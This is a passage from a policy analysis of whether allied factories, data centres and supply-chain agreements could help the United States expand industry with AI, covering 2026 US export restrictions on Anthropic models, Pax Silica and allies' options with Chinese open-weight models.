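The allies account for 26% of world manufacturing, but the United States could call on far less than that. Much of their capacity produces food, clothing and other goods of little use for this purpose, some plants would stop without Chinese parts, and most output already has buyers at home or elsewhere. Allied governments may also refuse to redirect production to the United States.

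The table applies these discounts in turn. The first row is measured, and the second uses the 47% share of medium- and high-technology goods in world manufacturing. The other fractions are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Share of world manufacturing (%) | Allies | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2024 | 26.1 | 17.3 | 27.7 |
| Medium- and high-technology goods only | 12.3 | 8.1 | 13.0 |
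| If a quarter of allied and American plants stop for lack of Chinese parts | 9.2 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| If plants can switch a third of their output to urgent needs | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| If governments withhold a third of the allied amount | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

On these assumptions, allies would contribute only about 2% of world manufacturing. That would still double what the United States could redirect alone, raising the total from less than half of China's amount to almost level with it.

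The combined total depends most on the assumption about Chinese parts, which affects American plants as well as allied ones. If a lack of those parts stopped half of the plants instead of a quarter, the total would fall to 2.7%, or 63% of China's. An allied programme to make magnets, motors and batteries could therefore do more than a promise of extra assembly lines. The table favours China in one respect, because it assumes that Chinese plants could run without allied chips, machine tools and chemicals.

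Domestic needs could also take more than two-thirds of allied output. According to Germany's Kiel Institute, the EU's draft investment law aims to raise manufacturing to 20% of the EU's economic output by 2035. European governments are rearming, and voters may object if a local factory sends transformers or air-defence missiles abroad while their own country is short of them. Customers have already booked most shipbuilding and turbine capacity for the next few years.

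### Whether the United States could rebuild first

AI might let the United States do without allied factories. Davidson takes seriously a future in which the country produces 99% of the world's output, and Leicht grants that AGI could help it expand very quickly. But Leicht doubts that a government would rely entirely on that expansion, because a lead of a few months might be too short for it.

The growth estimates support his caution, since a short head start is worth little while heavy industry is still in its slow first doubling. The United States would also depend on its allies most at the beginning, when it would need Japanese and German machine tools, South Korean transformers and Dutch lithography machines.

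The allies' bargaining power would then shrink, partly because of the machine tools they had sold. A machine tool can work for decades and help make other machines, so each one shipped to an American factory reduces the need for more. Goods that customers use up preserve leverage for longer. A chip plant, for example, needs fresh photoresist every week, and its lithography machines need spare parts and trained engineers. Leicht and Davidson both urge allies to negotiate early.

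American policy may not follow this logic, however. A president may prefer a slower expansion in Ohio to a faster one in Japan, for reasons that include jobs, votes and fear of relying on factories near China. The fight in Congress over foreign-built ships shows how strong that preference can be, even where allied yards are clearly cheaper.

### Whether allies could expand in time

How soon allies could deliver depends on the product. Shell makers such as Rheinmetall and allied robot companies could expand substantially within two or three years, but Japan's shipyards are almost fully booked through 2029. Rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Rhodium.

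Data centres may be the quickest large contribution allies can make. Rhodium expects China to have enough spare electricity by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice what it projects for the United States. China's less efficient chips would reduce that to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts, but power will still limit American companies more than Chinese ones. An ally with spare electricity could relieve the American power shortage in two years, while its factories were still expanding.

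Allies also have a reason to hurry, because AI companies may find power elsewhere if a country waits until its factories are ready. But data centres and factories compete for the same electricity and transformers, so a government that promises a gigawatt to an AI company may have less left for its smelters and steelworks.

### The limits on access in 2026

Allies would be taking a risk by rebuilding their factories around American models, because access to those models can be restricted. In April 2026 Anthropic released an early version of its Mythos model only to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) reports that these were 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. The White House then opposed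 a plan to widen the group to about 120, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the newsletter *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026).

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says officials were worried about a possible way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone late that evening (Kahn 2026).

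American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. More than 100 of them did so on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of talks, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said were about Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

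Leicht called the loss of Fable a "red herring" because Americans had lost it too, so allies were no worse off than they were. That holds for Fable, but Reed, who interviewed him, dates the recording to 19 June, a week before American organisations got Mythos back ahead of everyone else. Their earlier access suggests that allies can't count on equal access to the models that matter most for security. It is only weak evidence that Washington would keep ordinary commercial models from allies, because the gap lasted just a few days and Mythos is unusually good at hacking.

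For those models, Leicht thinks allied companies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. Reed mentioned a *Wired* report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that American officials suspected of having ties to China. If the report is accurate, American officials objected to access even for a company from a close ally.

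A factory could be more exposed to export controls than an office. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the controls can cover models built into a company's internal tools and automated agents, even when foreign employees use those models only indirectly. A South Korean shipyard whose planning system sends every query to an American model might have to stop using it overnight.

The two sides' threats also take effect at different speeds. A manufacturer that loses its supply of magnets or photoresist can run on stocks for a while, but nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre. The nearest equivalent is to download an open-weight model, which may be weaker but which no government can switch off.

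With a backup like that, depending on American models could still be worthwhile in peacetime. Suppose an American model raises a plant's output by 20%, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance of losing the model for three months. Even if the plant had no backup and stopped completely, it would lose only 2.5% of a year's output on average. But this average understates the danger, because a cut-off is most likely during a political crisis, when a government may most need its weapons plants and power grid. The risk therefore looks acceptable for a car factory but much less so for a missile factory.

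Access could also become scarcer without any government order. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that each new user of a frontier model takes up expensive computing, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. When computing is short, American firms might ask for priority access to it, as some members of Congress proposed for advanced chips. Leicht expects the newest capabilities to keep getting more expensive even as older ones become cheap.

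### What the agreements have produced

Pax Silica is the broadest American attempt to organise allied supply chains for AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it covers minerals, chips, computing, energy and models. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in June, after France at first objected. The declaration sets no production targets, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to output.

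Its terms could also limit what members do elsewhere. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter stating that members may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings thinks the immediate target is a rival Chinese organisation with 29 founding members. But the letter never names China, and its wording could also cover an allied group working on its own. The draft is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

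This fits a strategy that Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) describes, in which a great power offers AI in return for resources, manufacturing capacity and loyalty. Leicht recommends the same exchange to allies, but under this strategy Washington would set the terms.

Military schemes have produced somewhat more. In 2023, NATO leaders agreed a Defence Production Action Plan to combine members' orders, deal with industrial problems and make equipment more compatible. European shell output has since grown a great deal, but the plan may not explain all of that growth, because Rheinmetall had already agreed to buy its Spanish ammunition maker in 2022. In *U.S. and Allied Burden Sharing*, Barrie (2026) finds that allies are spending more and building stronger defence industries, and expects future cooperation to depend on their combined industrial capacity.

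| Scheme | Signed or promised | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | No agreed production targets |
| NATO's production plan | Agreement by all members in 2023 | Larger joint orders, with an unknown effect on output |
| Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience | Pentagon initiative launched in 2024 | First projects include radar repair in Australia |
| AUKUS, a pact between Australia, Britain and the United States | $3 billion from Australia for American submarine yards | About $1 billion paid by mid-2025, when yards were still finishing only about half as many submarines as planned |
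| South Korea's shipbuilding pledge | $150 billion | No deliveries yet from the Philadelphia yard's new orders |

The clearest physical results have come from narrower deals with a named factory and a paying customer, such as ship repairs in South Korea and missile co-production in Japan. Brookings draws a similar lesson from two European projects. Airbus became a world-class aircraft maker because one company was responsible for delivery and airlines placed firm orders. Gaia-X, a scheme for shared European cloud computing, had a standards association, little money and no single product, and never produced a serious competitor to American cloud companies.

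### Keeping capacity at home or turning to China

An ally that finds the American terms too demanding could keep its factories for its own needs and work with other middle powers instead. Brookings suggests a group of European countries, Japan and South Korea whose members would get shared computing, data and technology in proportion to what they contributed. They would still buy American models and chips, but no single supplier could shut down their most important systems.

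An independent frontier model would be a much bigger step. Leicht estimates that a coalition of democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, using about 3 million advanced chips, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. That estimate is a little over half of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, so it may well be too low. The project would also need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Leicht expects it won't happen and prefers cooperation with the United States, but he considers an independent model the only complete protection if access to the best models proves essential.

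Allies have bargaining power because American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory. Davidson proposes that they threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington denies them access. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a weapon because that would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid.

An allied threat to sell advanced chipmaking machines to China has limited credibility. American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Chinese engineers would also study any machines they bought, so the allies could lose their monopoly permanently. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection against China and North Korea, so Washington has many ways to retaliate outside technology.

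For an ally, using Chinese models is much easier than siding with China. ORF Middle East, a think tank, considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work at a fraction of the American price. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model in April 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. A German manufacturer could run such a model on its own computers for routine work, pay for an American one only for the hardest problems, and keep operating if Washington cut off its access. This would weaken the United States' bargaining position, because allies that relied less on American models would offer less in return for them.

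China could stop publishing its best models once foreign companies depend on them, and some buyers will not accept Chinese software in a power grid or a weapons plant. A wider industrial partnership with China would be riskier. China has blocked SoftBank from buying ABB's robot business in the country, tightened its controls on exports to Japan and pushed foreign suppliers out of its market. The Centre for European Reform's *Europe's door to Chinese tech investment is still ajar* argues that European governments have learned to stop Chinese takeovers but find new Chinese factories in Europe harder to deal with. These factories would add jobs and output in Europe but leave decisions about technology and investment to their owners in China.

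Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to prefer their own deals with Washington to a project led by the EU, which has often failed to build what it announced. An independent group without Japan and South Korea would still have ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors, but it would lack most of the photoresist and high-bandwidth memory that give the allies their strongest leverage over American AI.
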